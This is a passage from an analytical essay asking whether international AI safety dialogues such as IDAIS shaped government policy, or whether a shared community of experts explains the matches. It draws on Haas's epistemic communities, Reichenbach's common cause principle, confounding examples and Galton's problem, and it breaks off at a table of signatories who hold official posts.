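More recent work also finds that experts' views vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns for the years to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent of them chose, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. Experts also disagree about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize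 Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

AI experts disagree with one another, which limits what the smaller community of safety researchers can explain. A minister who consulted AI experts at random would hear conflicting advice, and a minister in another country might hear a different mix. Safety researchers could have caused two governments to write the same thing only if both governments chose advisers from that community, or if someone close to both had already chosen such advisers for them.

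### Shared standards of evidence

Haas's third element is an important part of what separates experts from campaigners. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, makes the same point.

Safety researchers have partly developed their own standards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and so lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. Researchers within it may well agree on what makes a good argument, but outsiders often do not accept their standards.

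The dispute over surveys is an example. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers who received the 2023 questionnaire. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined to answer after reading the questions because he thought that asking for a probability of extinction already promoted the idea that AI threatens it. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly object that asking for a number hides how uncertain scientists are. People who forecast AI risk, however, treat such numbers as useful evidence.

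The same problem arises with evidence for policy. In 2025, twenty scholars published a proposal in *Science* for basing AI policy on evidence. Their lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that one immediate challenge was "figuring out what counts as credible evidence". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code under which safety researchers would document their methods, disclose the results of adversarial tests and share their materials so that outsiders could check them. Proposing such a code implies that researchers do not already follow one.

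Like Adler's arms controllers, AI safety researchers study a catastrophe nobody can observe, so it would be unfair to reject them as an epistemic community for that reason. But game theory gave many arms controllers a common way to argue, whereas safety researchers argue from forecasts, philosophy and laboratory experiments, and some trust one of these much more than the others. As experiments accumulate, researchers may come to agree more easily on how to test a model than on how to estimate the chance of extinction.

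### A common policy aim, or a movement

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, was among the first to apply Haas's definition to AI. He found "a strong set of shared causal beliefs and notions of validity" and common policy projects. He did not measure the beliefs, and he was writing partly about his own colleagues, as a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His article is more useful as a record of what people did. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on autonomous weapons that first appeared in 2015. Fifty researchers in these fields boycotted a Korean university over its work with an arms company until it promised not to develop such weapons. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, which Google then chose not to renew.

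These are the methods of a social movement or a trade union, and Belfield analysed them both as the work of experts and as workers' bargaining. His "AI community" included campaigners, graduate students and employees of charities. Google's managers may have given in because skilled engineers were hard to replace. If so, the engineers' knowledge of AI mattered only because it made them valuable staff.

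Belfield reported doubts about whether experts on military AI were united enough to repeat what Adler's community had done for the 1972 treaty. In 2019, Matthijs Maas had also compared military AI with nuclear weapons and argued that organised communities of experts can help achieve arms control. By the time Belfield wrote, the campaigners had put autonomous weapons on the agenda of international talks but had not won a ban.

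Safety researchers broadly agree that governments and companies should take more care with powerful AI, but they agree less on what that requires. When Field asked how soon the world should build AGI, safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", though he saw little consensus within or between professional groups. Someone who wants to stop development for decades could sign the same statement as someone who wants better tests before each release, just as disarmers and arms controllers once supported the same treaty.

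Commercial interests also make it harder to judge whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that investors had put about $268 million into safety start-ups, which gain when governments require the services they sell. Frazier thought the presence of AI developers made the community harder to dismiss, since developers understand the technology and could lose from strict rules. Haas would have wanted to know what these companies would do if the evidence changed. A start-up that sells safety tests has a reason to keep recommending them even if the risks turn out to be small.

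The core that Ahmed and colleagues studied comes close to being an epistemic community by Haas's four elements, though its causal beliefs are less well documented than its values. The wider group of people who sign letters about AI looks more like one of Sabatier's advocacy coalitions, with the core as its most expert members.

### Influence in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

A united community can still lack influence. Belfield was optimistic about the AI community's access to officials. It had contributed to more than thirty national and international AI strategies, and 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society had advised the European Commission on trustworthy AI. The EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that the coming law would build on their work. But these advisers represented many interests, so their success does not mean that the Commission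 listened to safety researchers in particular.

In the thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) studied the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He found that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country, which he blamed on competition between the great powers. American officials under Biden were receptive at first, but political division, pressure for deregulation and strategic rivalry then reversed US policy. Chinese officials supported AI ethics principles and brought some of the experts into official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

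Critics of the field often credit it with far more power. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues in describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues themselves argued that members' jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations guaranteed them a continuing voice in the debate. Frazier, however, pointed out in May 2024 that an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had won headlines without slowing the companies down.

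Kalish's finding is weaker evidence against the common-cause explanation than it seems, because he asked whether influence lasted, and a community needs to influence a text only while officials are writing it. In his account, American officials were most open to safety researchers under Biden, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration. The community could therefore have helped to write a paragraph in 2023 and still have lost its influence by 2025.

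### One community or two

Chinese experts also worked to bring catastrophic AI risks to their government's attention. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced that work in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They describe the leading figures, four of whom stand out, as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their reputation and contacts to get an idea adopted.

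| Person | Position | Connection to the Chinese state | Work with foreign experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist, Tsinghua University | Received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping | Helped to convene IDAIS |
| Xue Lan | Policy scholar, Tsinghua University | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet | Signed IDAIS statements; wrote with Yao and Western scientists in *Science* |
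| Fu Ying | Head of a security studies centre, Tsinghua University | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Her centre holds talks on AI with American think tanks |
| Zeng Yi | AI researcher, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sits on a national committee on AI governance | Served on a UN advisory body; contributed to the International AI Safety Report |

Their concerns predated IDAIS. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, and by 2019 Fu was leading work on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. At the time, Chinese regulators were more interested in "content security", which meant keeping AI from producing material the Party did not want people to see.

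In 2023 the Chinese experts became more visible abroad. In May, Zeng and others signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Several of their colleagues signed the Ditchley statement in October, and a Chinese delegation went to Bletchley Park in November. There Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety, which gave the Chinese experts a model. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark brought up the subject of a Chinese institute. A month later the Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", although the official explanation covered jobs, privacy and international relations but not the possibility that AI might escape human control.

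After months of competition between Chinese institutions, the experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025. Fu said it had government support. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for the association, which existed mainly to represent China abroad. They thought the government might have backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions. Based on a speech Xi gave that spring, they also thought its members might be influencing his thinking.

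The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already described concern spreading from China's elite technical community to its top policy circles. Singer and colleagues traced the new association's origins to Bletchley, a meeting of governments, and listed the Ditchley statement only as one of several earlier events. Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Scott Singer*, so he had no obvious reason to play down unofficial meetings.

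These Chinese experts and their Western colleagues arguably belong to one community. They have signed the same warnings, written for the same journal and worked on the same international report, and they increasingly use the same tests. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same three researchers reported that Shanghai AI Laboratory had used software from Britain's AI institute to evaluate models for dangers such as strategic deception, and had studied much the same risks as British and American teams. Their use of the same software is unusually concrete evidence of a shared standard of validity.

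The Chinese experts also answer to a different government, and the difference is visible in their language and positions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so scientists and censors can both call for more of it and mean different things. The association's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Fu has publicly disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, which are a Chinese speciality. Bengio warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe, and Fu replied that openness makes problems easier to detect. They disagree about causes, and Fu's position also matches the interests of Chinese companies.

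Nobody has shown how far ordinary researchers in the United States and China agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying experts in both countries on the main risks and the best remedies, and predicts that their answers would conflict, with no clear majority. It also predicts that opinions will converge as the risks become more obvious, and that dialogue would speed this up. Existing surveys reveal little about this, since only 8 per cent of the researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked were in China, and all of them had to answer in English.

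AI safety researchers are best described for now as two national communities that overlap in a small group of senior people. That overlap is enough for a common cause, because it includes the people officials are most likely to consult. A dialogue could still make a difference to researchers who rarely meet their foreign colleagues, but less to someone like Zeng, who had several other places to meet Western experts.

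### Strong and weak common causes

A tight community with access to officials is a strong common cause of both dialogue statements and official texts, so a match between the two is weak evidence that the dialogue shaped policy. Beijing comes closest to having such a community. If a phrase about human control appeared in both an IDAIS statement and a Chinese plan, Xue could have supplied it to both, and the norms of 2021 suggest that he could have thought of it without attending a dialogue abroad.

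A loose or powerless community is a weak common cause, because its members either gave officials conflicting advice or could not get officials to take it. If Kalish is right about Washington, safety researchers are a poor explanation for an American policy of 2025 or 2026 that resembles an IDAIS statement. But the American scientists at IDAIS belong to the same community and would have had the same trouble persuading officials at home. The community's weakness therefore strengthens the case for the dialogue's influence only if the dialogue's ideas could reach Washington another way, for example because a Chinese official who met the scientists in Beijing later raised their proposal in talks with the Americans.

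## The common-cause argument, premise by premise

Suppose a dialogue's statement asks governments to make AI developers report serious incidents within three days. Eight months later a government publishes a plan containing the same rule, and the organisers claim credit. A sceptic who suspects one community of experts shaped both texts could reply in four steps.

1. The idea appears in the dialogue's statement and later in the official text.
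2. A community of experts already held the idea before the dialogue met.
3. That community could reach both the people who drafted the statement and the people who drafted the official text.
4. So the match alone does not show that the dialogue influenced the official text.

The conclusion is about the match as evidence. It would still be true if the scientists had persuaded the minister over dinner, because anyone who knew about the dinner would have evidence besides the match. A sceptic who says that the dialogue had no influence is making a further claim, which needs its own evidence.

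### The same idea in both texts

Anyone can check the first premise by reading the two documents, but the reader has to decide what counts as the same idea. A shared limit of three days is as telling as the pupils' wrong date, and much more so than a shared call for "more openness about accidents". Two texts may also use the same word differently, since the Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security".

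The more proposals a statement contains, the more likely it is that at least one will match later policy by chance. Suppose a statement contains 20 proposals, and each has a one in ten chance of appearing in a government's next plan whether or not anyone holds a dialogue. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one proposal appears is 88 per cent. Organisers who publish long lists will therefore nearly always have an adopted proposal to cite, even if their dialogue had no effect.

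To establish the order of events, a researcher needs the date of the official draft, because officials work on a text for months before they publish it. If a civil servant wrote the three-day rule in February, the scientists published theirs in March and the ministry released its plan in November, then the ministry had the rule first, even though the scientists published it first. The scientists could even have got the idea from the ministry, since ideas moved in that direction in Sarah Beran's account of the talks on military contacts.

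### An idea that experts already held

For the second premise, the sceptic needs early documents of the kind Haas recommended, in this case from before the meeting. They have to show that enough experts held the idea, firmly enough, that an official who asked several of them for advice would probably have heard it. One forgotten article is not sufficient evidence, because in a large field somebody has proposed almost everything. If it were sufficient, the second premise would be true of almost any idea and so would not help explain where a particular one came from.

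The community may have held only a vaguer version of the idea, wanting compulsory incident reports for years without ever naming a deadline. Its views would then explain why both texts require reports, but not the three-day deadline. The organisers could still reasonably claim credit for the deadline, though not for the general idea.

### A route to both sets of drafters

The third premise is usually easy to establish for the dialogue, because the scientists who sign its statement tend to be members of the community. It is harder to establish for officials. Names that recur on delegation lists are one sign of access, but not every contact leaves such a record. Haas drew on research into domestic politics which found that small networks of specialists set agendas and draft policies outside formal channels, and bring new ideas to officials. The lack of a recorded meeting therefore doesn't show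 that the experts had no route to officials.

Experts can also lose access to officials. Haas reported that scholars who studied informal alliances between officials of different governments found that these links weakened as an issue became more prominent and national leaders took it over. Similarly, a community that could call the right official in 2023 may have found by 2026 that the president's office was handling the subject. The sceptic therefore has to show that the community had access when officials were writing the policy.

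The premise requires only that the community *could* reach both sets of drafters. That is enough for a conclusion about evidence, just as the teacher could doubt that one pupil had copied without seeing either of them open the textbook. To claim that the community actually supplied the clause, the sceptic would have to show who gave it to whom, which is the same burden the organisers face.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

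The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this kind of reasoning an exact form in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. His principle starts from two events that occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), where P stands for probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), he held that such a correlation exists because A causes B, because B causes A, or because an earlier event C causes both. A common cause C has to meet four conditions, in which P(A | C) means the probability of A given that C has happened:

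- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two inequalities mean that C makes both events more likely. The two equations describe what Reichenbach called screening off. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm. Someone who sees only the barometer can use it to predict storms. Once she knows that the pressure has fallen, the barometer doesn't help her predict the storm any better, and the storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken.

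A simple diagram can represent the dispute about dialogues, with C for the community, D for the dialogue's statement and T for the official text. One arrow runs from C to D and another from C to T, and the dispute is over whether a third runs from D to T. If it doesn't, and the community is the only common cause, then C screens off D from T, so among the ideas the community held, officials would adopt those in the statement no more often than the rest. If the third arrow exists and the dialogue helps ideas get adopted, officials would adopt those in the statement more often.

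Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre company shows that a common cause can explain a correlation without explaining every case. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and one night in ten the food is bad. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3 per cent of nights. Both are ill on 7.3 per cent, and the shared meals explain all of the excess. Yet if both are ill tonight, the probability that they ate bad food is about 88 per cent. On roughly one in eight such nights, the food was fine and they fell ill together by coincidence.

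The Ditchley statement and the Bletchley Declaration are a single case, like one night at the theatre. A principle about correlations cannot settle what happened in a single case, so a historian has to trace the events step by step. The Encyclopedia gives the example of fried fish. Moors in Spain and Portugal battered and fried seafood in the thirteenth century. Sephardic Jews later took the technique to Britain and Portuguese traders took it to Japan, so fish and chips and tempura have a common origin. People know this from tracing the recipe's history, without using probabilities.

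Some correlations have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so in years when one is high, the other tends to be high too. Scientists' warnings about AI and official texts on AI could likewise both increase every year without much connection between them, and a researcher who only counted documents would find a strong correlation.

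Some correlations have several common causes. If both texts depend on the community and also on some alarming incident, they will still be correlated after we allow for the community, and the organisers would be wrong to attribute the remaining correlation to their own influence. Mathematicians have proved that some hidden common cause can in principle explain any correlation, so nobody can refute a sceptic who doesn't name hers. She has to say which community she means and let others check its members, their beliefs and their access.

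### A thousand invented ideas

An invented example shows how large a misleading correlation can be. Imagine 1,000 policy ideas about AI. C is true for half of them, meaning that the community already held the idea and could reach officials, so P(C) = 0.5. Dialogue statements include 80 per cent of the community's ideas and 10 per cent of the others, so P(D | C) = 0.8 and P(D | not C) = 0.1. Officials adopt 60 per cent of the community's ideas and 10 per cent of the others, so P(T | C) = 0.6 and P(T | not C) = 0.1. The officials never read the statements, so D has no effect on T.

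The "No influence" column shows how many ideas officials adopt in this world. One or two of the numbers are different in the other two columns.

| Ideas | Total | No influence | Some influence | No influence, more persuasive community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community held them, in a statement | 400 | 240 | 280 | 280 |
| Community held them, in no statement | 100 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Community did not hold them, in a statement | 50 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
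| Community did not hold them, in no statement | 450 | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| **P(T given D)** | | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **P(T given not D)** | | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Officials adopt 54 per cent of the ideas that appear in statements (245 of 450) and 19 per cent of the others (105 of 550), even though the statements have no influence. Organisers who saw only these totals would conclude that putting an idea in a statement nearly tripled its chances of adoption. This is confounding, the error of treating one effect of a common cause as the cause of another.

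Now suppose the dialogue has a real effect, so that including one of the community's ideas in a statement raises the chance that officials adopt that idea from 0.6 to 0.7. P(T | D) then rises to 0.63, and P(T | not D) stays at 0.19.

An observer who cannot see C cannot tell these two worlds apart. He sees 0.63, but he cannot know that 0.54 is the figure to expect if the dialogue does nothing. In the last column the dialogue again has no effect, but the community is a little more persuasive, and officials adopt 70 per cent of its ideas and 8 per cent of the others. The observer sees 0.63 and 0.19, the same figures he would see if the dialogue had helped. The counts behind the two columns differ by one idea in each group, and slightly finer probabilities would remove that difference.

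If he could see C, he would only need to look at the community's own ideas. If the dialogues have no influence, officials adopt 60 per cent of these ideas, whether or not a dialogue took them up. If the dialogues have some influence, officials adopt 70 per cent of the ideas that appear in statements and 60 per cent of the rest. In the case with the more persuasive community, officials adopt 70 per cent of both groups.

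A match is still some evidence of influence. Suppose someone thinks "no influence" and "some influence" are equally likely, and then learns that an idea from a statement has appeared in an official text. If the probability of this was 0.54 without influence and 0.63 with it, she should raise her estimate of the chance of influence from 50 per cent to about 54. The same match could have been much stronger evidence if the community had never held the idea. If an influential dialogue would have raised the chance of adopting such an idea from 0.1 to 0.4, she should raise her estimate from 50 per cent to 80.

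Even in a world where dialogues influence policy, they do not cause most matches. With some influence, 285 ideas appear in both a statement and an official text. If the dialogue never talked officials out of an idea, it caused them to adopt 40 of these, or about one in seven. An organiser in that world who claimed credit for every match would be wrong about roughly six in seven, even though the dialogue did have influence.

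The example also limits what the sceptic can explain by pointing to the community. If the dialogue has no effect, officials cannot adopt ideas in statements at a higher rate than the community's ideas, or ideas outside statements at a lower rate than ideas the community never held. So if officials adopt ideas from statements nearly three times as often as other ideas, the community's support must raise the chance of adoption by at least the same factor. In the first column, it raises the chance sixfold. If officials mostly ignored the community, its support could not produce so large a gap, and the sceptic would have to find another common cause or admit that the dialogue had some influence.

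### Friends who behave alike

Researchers who study social networks have the same problem explaining why friends behave alike. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate it with a question parents ask. If Joey jumped off a bridge, would his friend Ian jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. Or both might be thrill-seekers, who became friends through a shared love of roller coasters and jump off bridges for the same reason. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did in November 1940.

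These explanations differ in what would happen if someone held Joey back. Ian would be less likely to jump if Joey's example inspired him, but just as likely if they are friends because both seek thrills. Cancelling the meeting is the equivalent of holding Joey back for a dialogue.

Social scientists call the tendency of similar people to form ties *homophily*, and the spread of behaviour from one person to another *contagion*. Shalizi and Thomas showed that nobody can separate the two by observation alone if a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Suppose two boys, Ian and Joey, are friends because they have similar characters. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his character, and therefore to Ian's, which helps to predict what Ian will do next. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no effect on him. Longer records of both boys or the addition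 of a third friend would not solve the problem.

Their result concerns what statisticians call identification. An effect is identifiable if any two processes that differ in its size would produce different observations. The invented ideas fail this test, because the observer saw the same figures in a world with some influence as in a world with none. Dialogues pose a very similar problem. An official who agrees to meet visiting AI scientists was probably already interested in the subject, and that interest may explain both the meeting and the clause he later writes.

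*Contagion* also has a clever defence that resembles the argument from dates. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who had studied whether obesity spreads between friends, looked at friendships that only one of the two people had named. If Ian names Joey but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared environment should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people. Each person had a hidden trait, tended to befriend similar people, and had no effect on anyone else. The difference between the two directions should therefore have been positive in about half of the 5,000 runs, but it was positive in about 77 per cent.

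An organiser might similarly argue that ideas almost always appear in scientists' statements before they appear in official texts. But the same pattern would appear if both groups had taken the ideas from a third, because scientists who meet for three days and publish at once will usually be ahead of a ministry that has to consult lawyers and other departments.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily, in which people form ties because they are alike, from environmental confounding, in which people with ties are also exposed to the same things. In a case of homophily, two students may become friends because both are recovering from injuries, and gain weight because neither can exercise. Environmental confounding occurs when two friends gain weight because a fast-food restaurant has opened near their college. A cyberattack that alarmed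 scientists and ministers in the same week would also be a source of environmental confounding, and a researcher who had measured everyone's prior beliefs would still have missed it.

Shalizi and Thomas also pointed to a partial remedy from other researchers, who compared a friend's apparent influence with that of an equally similar person who could not have had any. Applied to dialogues, this would mean finding another text by the same experts that officials could not have read, perhaps because the experts had not yet shared it when the officials finished drafting. If the official text resembled the dialogue's statement much more than it resembled the other text, the community's shared views would be a poor explanation for the difference.

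### Galton's problem

Organisers can sometimes point to more than one government. If six governments adopt the three-day rule after a dialogue, their decisions may not be six separate pieces of evidence of the dialogue's influence, so they may not be much better evidence than one.

Anthropologists met this difficulty in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor compared the customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often two customs occurred together. Among more than thirty peoples, parents took a name from their child, such as "father of Mary". In 22 cases the husband also lived among his wife's family, compared with 11 expected by chance, and in 14 he ceremonially avoided her relatives, compared with 4 expected by chance. Tylor took such associations as signs of causes at work "over the whole range of mankind".

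When Tylor presented the work, the statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed the customs from their neighbours, and others might have inherited them from common ancestors. Tylor had counted them as separate trials, but ten villages that all learned two customs from the same ancestral village provide little more evidence than one village would.

Political scientists still call this Galton's problem. In *Transnational diffusion*, Gilardi points out that the units in a comparative study are seldom independent of one another, and that national welfare policies often seem to come from the same blueprint. When one government's policy choices depend on another's, the process is usually called *diffusion*. According to *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, Zachary Elkins and Beth Simmons proposed diffusion as one of three explanations for clusters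 of similar policies. The other two are that governments respond in similar ways to similar conditions, and that they coordinate, willingly or under pressure.

Any of the three could explain why the six governments have a three-day rule. One government might have adopted it and the other five copied it, in which case the organisers have at most one success to explain. All six might have suffered the same kind of cyberattack, or signed a treaty that required the rule. Counting matching laws cannot show which of these happened. Gilardi (2016) observes that researchers of diffusion are more interested in the process than in whether policies end up alike.

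Galton's problem affects the sceptic's evidence as well. If she finds fourteen papers that recommended the rule before the dialogue met, thirteen of them may have cited the other one and repeated its recommendation. The problem also complicates the comparison Haas recommended between countries where a community was active and countries where it was not. If a country without the experts copies a neighbour that has them, the two policies will look alike, and a researcher may conclude that the experts made no difference in either place.

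### When the dialogue changes the community

The argument so far assumes that the community influences both the dialogue and officials, but is not influenced by the dialogue. Supporters of dialogues can reasonably object that meetings also help to build communities, as Haas thought. Scientists who come home more willing to defend an idea may persuade officials who have never read the statement. Part of the community's strength is then a result of the dialogue, though the sceptic has counted it as a cause.

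Shalizi and Thomas give this objection some support with a second simulation. They divided a network into two clusters by a fixed trait and had each person make an initial choice by coin flip. Randomly selected people then nearly always copied the choice of a random neighbour. After a few hundred steps, the two clusters tended to prefer different choices. The trait looked like a cause of the choice, but it had no direct effect, and the whole pattern came from copying. Similarly, a researcher who surveys AI safety researchers and finds them all in favour of a rule could wrongly attribute their agreement to similar training when they had talked one another into it at meetings.

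The solution is to treat the community before the meeting separately from the community after it. Before the meeting, the community is a possible common cause, because it can affect both the statement and the official text. After the meeting, it may be a mediator, a step on the path from the dialogue to the official text. If so, holding it fixed hides the part of the dialogue's effect that passes through it.

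For example, suppose a community supports 200 ideas only weakly, and a dialogue discusses 100 of them, chosen at random. Afterwards the community strongly supports 70 of the discussed ideas and 30 of the others. Officials pay no attention to the dialogue itself, but they adopt 60 per cent of the ideas with strong support and 10 per cent of those with weak support. They therefore adopt 45 of the discussed ideas (42 with strong support and 3 with weak) and 25 of the others (18 and 7). The dialogue has raised the adoption rate from 25 per cent to 45 per cent.

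A careful researcher worried about common causes might compare only ideas with equal support, but measure that support after the meeting. Among the strongly supported ideas, she would find that officials adopted 60 per cent of those the dialogue discussed and 60 per cent of the rest. Among the weakly supported ones, both figures would be 10 per cent. She would conclude that the dialogue had done nothing and miss an effect of 20 percentage points.

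Her figures are what we would expect if a community screens off a statement from an official text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fork, in which C causes both D and T, produces the same pattern of correlations as a chain, in which D causes C and C causes T. The dates can distinguish the fork from the chain. Support that existed before the meeting cannot be a result of it, unless people changed their positions in anticipation of it.

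Holding the later community fixed can hide the dialogue's effect, and it can also make the dialogue look harmful. Suppose an alarming incident can also strengthen support for an idea, and that it frightens officials directly. Strongly supported ideas that no dialogue discussed would then more often owe their support to an incident, and officials would favor them more because the incident had frightened them. Among strongly supported ideas, officials would therefore favor those from the dialogue less than the others. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a *collider*. Holding it fixed makes its causes, here the dialogue and the incident, correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

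Haas recognised a version of the difficulty. He wrote that until scholars explained how ideas emerge, spread and win out over others, it would be hard to argue that ideas were independent variables rather than just intervening ones. He also thought that a community's influence and the ideas it carries may reinforce each other. If dialogues helped to build a community, that community is partly an intervening variable, and its success with officials is partly due to the dialogues.

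The objection is a good reason to insist on the word "before" in the second premise. The match is still not proof, because it does not show whether the meeting strengthened the community. But showing that experts already held an idea does not show that the dialogue had no effect. Thirty people might have half believed the idea before the dialogue, and three hundred might have been ready to defend it to a minister afterwards. Influence that passes through the community also meets the definition of direct influence, since without the dialogue the official text would have been different.

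The right baseline depends on how much of the series is being judged. For the London meeting of April 2026, it is the community that existed just before that meeting, though the four earlier meetings may have helped shape that community. For IDAIS as a whole, it is the community as it was before October 2023. Even then the experts had already attended other conferences, some of them Track II dialogues, so judging the whole practice would mean going back further still.

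### Early texts and spare causes

A dialogue may also change when a text appears without changing its wording. Suppose the ministry's lawyers would have finished the three-day rule by December on their own, but in March they receive the dialogue's statement, copy its wording and publish the rule in June. A researcher who compares documents the following year will find the same rule she would have found without the dialogue. But the dialogue did have direct influence, because developers had to report their accidents for six months in which they could otherwise have kept quiet. She would have seen this only if she had checked what the law was in September.

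Now suppose that the dialogue's statement and a report from the national academy of sciences reach the minister on the same morning. Both recommend the rule, and she would have acted on either alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of several causes was enough for the result, so removing any one of them would not have changed it. A researcher who asks whether the rule would exist without the dialogue, and then whether it would exist without the academy, gets the answer yes both times. The researcher seems forced to conclude that neither mattered, although the minister would not have acted without at least one of them.

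The dialogue had no direct influence, because the text would have had the same content on the same day without it. The academy's influence was no greater, even though the two together brought the rule about. If the academy's report had instead been going to come a week later, the dialogue would have had direct influence, because it would have brought the rule about one week sooner.

A redundant dialogue can still have been worth funding. Suppose the statement and the report each have a 70 per cent chance of reaching the minister, independently of each other, and she acts if she receives either. She then acts with probability 0.7 if only the report is sent and 0.91 if both are, since both would have to fail to arrive for her not to act. Judged in advance, the dialogue adds 21 percentage points to the chance that she acts, even though in 49 per cent of cases both documents arrive and the dialogue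 was unnecessary. A historian who concludes that the dialogue made no difference in one of those cases and a foundation that decides to fund the next meeting can therefore both be right.

### Looking only at ideas that succeeded

People usually investigate influence after an idea has succeeded. They take a new law, look for earlier versions of its clauses and find one in a dialogue's statement. In the invented world where dialogues have no influence, officials adopt 350 ideas, and 245 of these (70 per cent) had appeared in a statement. In the world where dialogues have some influence, the figure is 285 of 390 (73 per cent). Someone who works backwards from successes will find that about seven in ten adopted ideas had appeared in a statement, which will look like evidence of influence in either world.

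Like the studies of single successful treaties, this method leaves out the failures. In the world without influence, statements contained another 205 ideas that officials ignored, and counting them would show how often dialogues' proposals fail. The method also leaves out the community's 60 successes in that world that no dialogue had taken up, which would show how well the community's ideas do on their own.

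Organisers have little reason to collect either, because publicising a proposal that nobody adopted does not help them raise money. Sceptics also select their evidence when they search the archives for an earlier source only after someone has claimed influence, and stop as soon as they find one. A fairer study would list every proposal in a dialogue's statements before checking what officials did with any of them. It would also list proposals that the same experts made elsewhere at about the same time but that no dialogue discussed.

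## Shared members and shared funders

A sceptic who argues that one community shaped both a dialogue's statement and an official text has to show how that community reached both sets of drafters. One person may have worked on both documents, or one donor may have funded both the dialogue and the experts who advised a government. Such connections leave public records, because IDAIS publishes its signatories' names and many foundations publish their grants.

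### Who signed, and how often

The organisers' lists in International Dialogues on AI Safety name 58 people as signatories of the first four statements. Twenty-eight signed at least twice. Six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Gillian Hadfield (a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University), Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Gleave runs FAR.AI and Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, so two of the six were organisers. A second version of the lists, also titled International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists Ya-Qin Zhang as a Venice signatory, which would make him the seventh person to sign all four.

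The share of repeat signatories grew as the series went on. In Beijing, 11 of the 24 signatories had already signed the Ditchley statement. In Venice, 16 of 31 had signed at least one earlier statement, and in Shanghai 21 of 32 had. According to Tsinghua IIIS, all four founders signed again in London. When two in three signatories have signed before, a proposal repeated from one statement to the next may have gained no new support outside the group.

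The organisers could interpret the same figures more favourably. People who meet year after year may persuade one another, in which case the dialogues helped build a community, as Haas thought conferences could. To test this, a researcher would need to check what the 28 regulars wrote before their first meeting.

The signatory lists also leave out some of the contact. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua University to discuss AI safety with Yao and his colleagues. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting that his institute helped host, but he is not listed as a signatory.

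### Experts with official posts

Eight of the 58 signatories are listed with a post in a government or intergovernmental body, or in a group that advises governments or sets standards.

| Person | Statements signed | Post |
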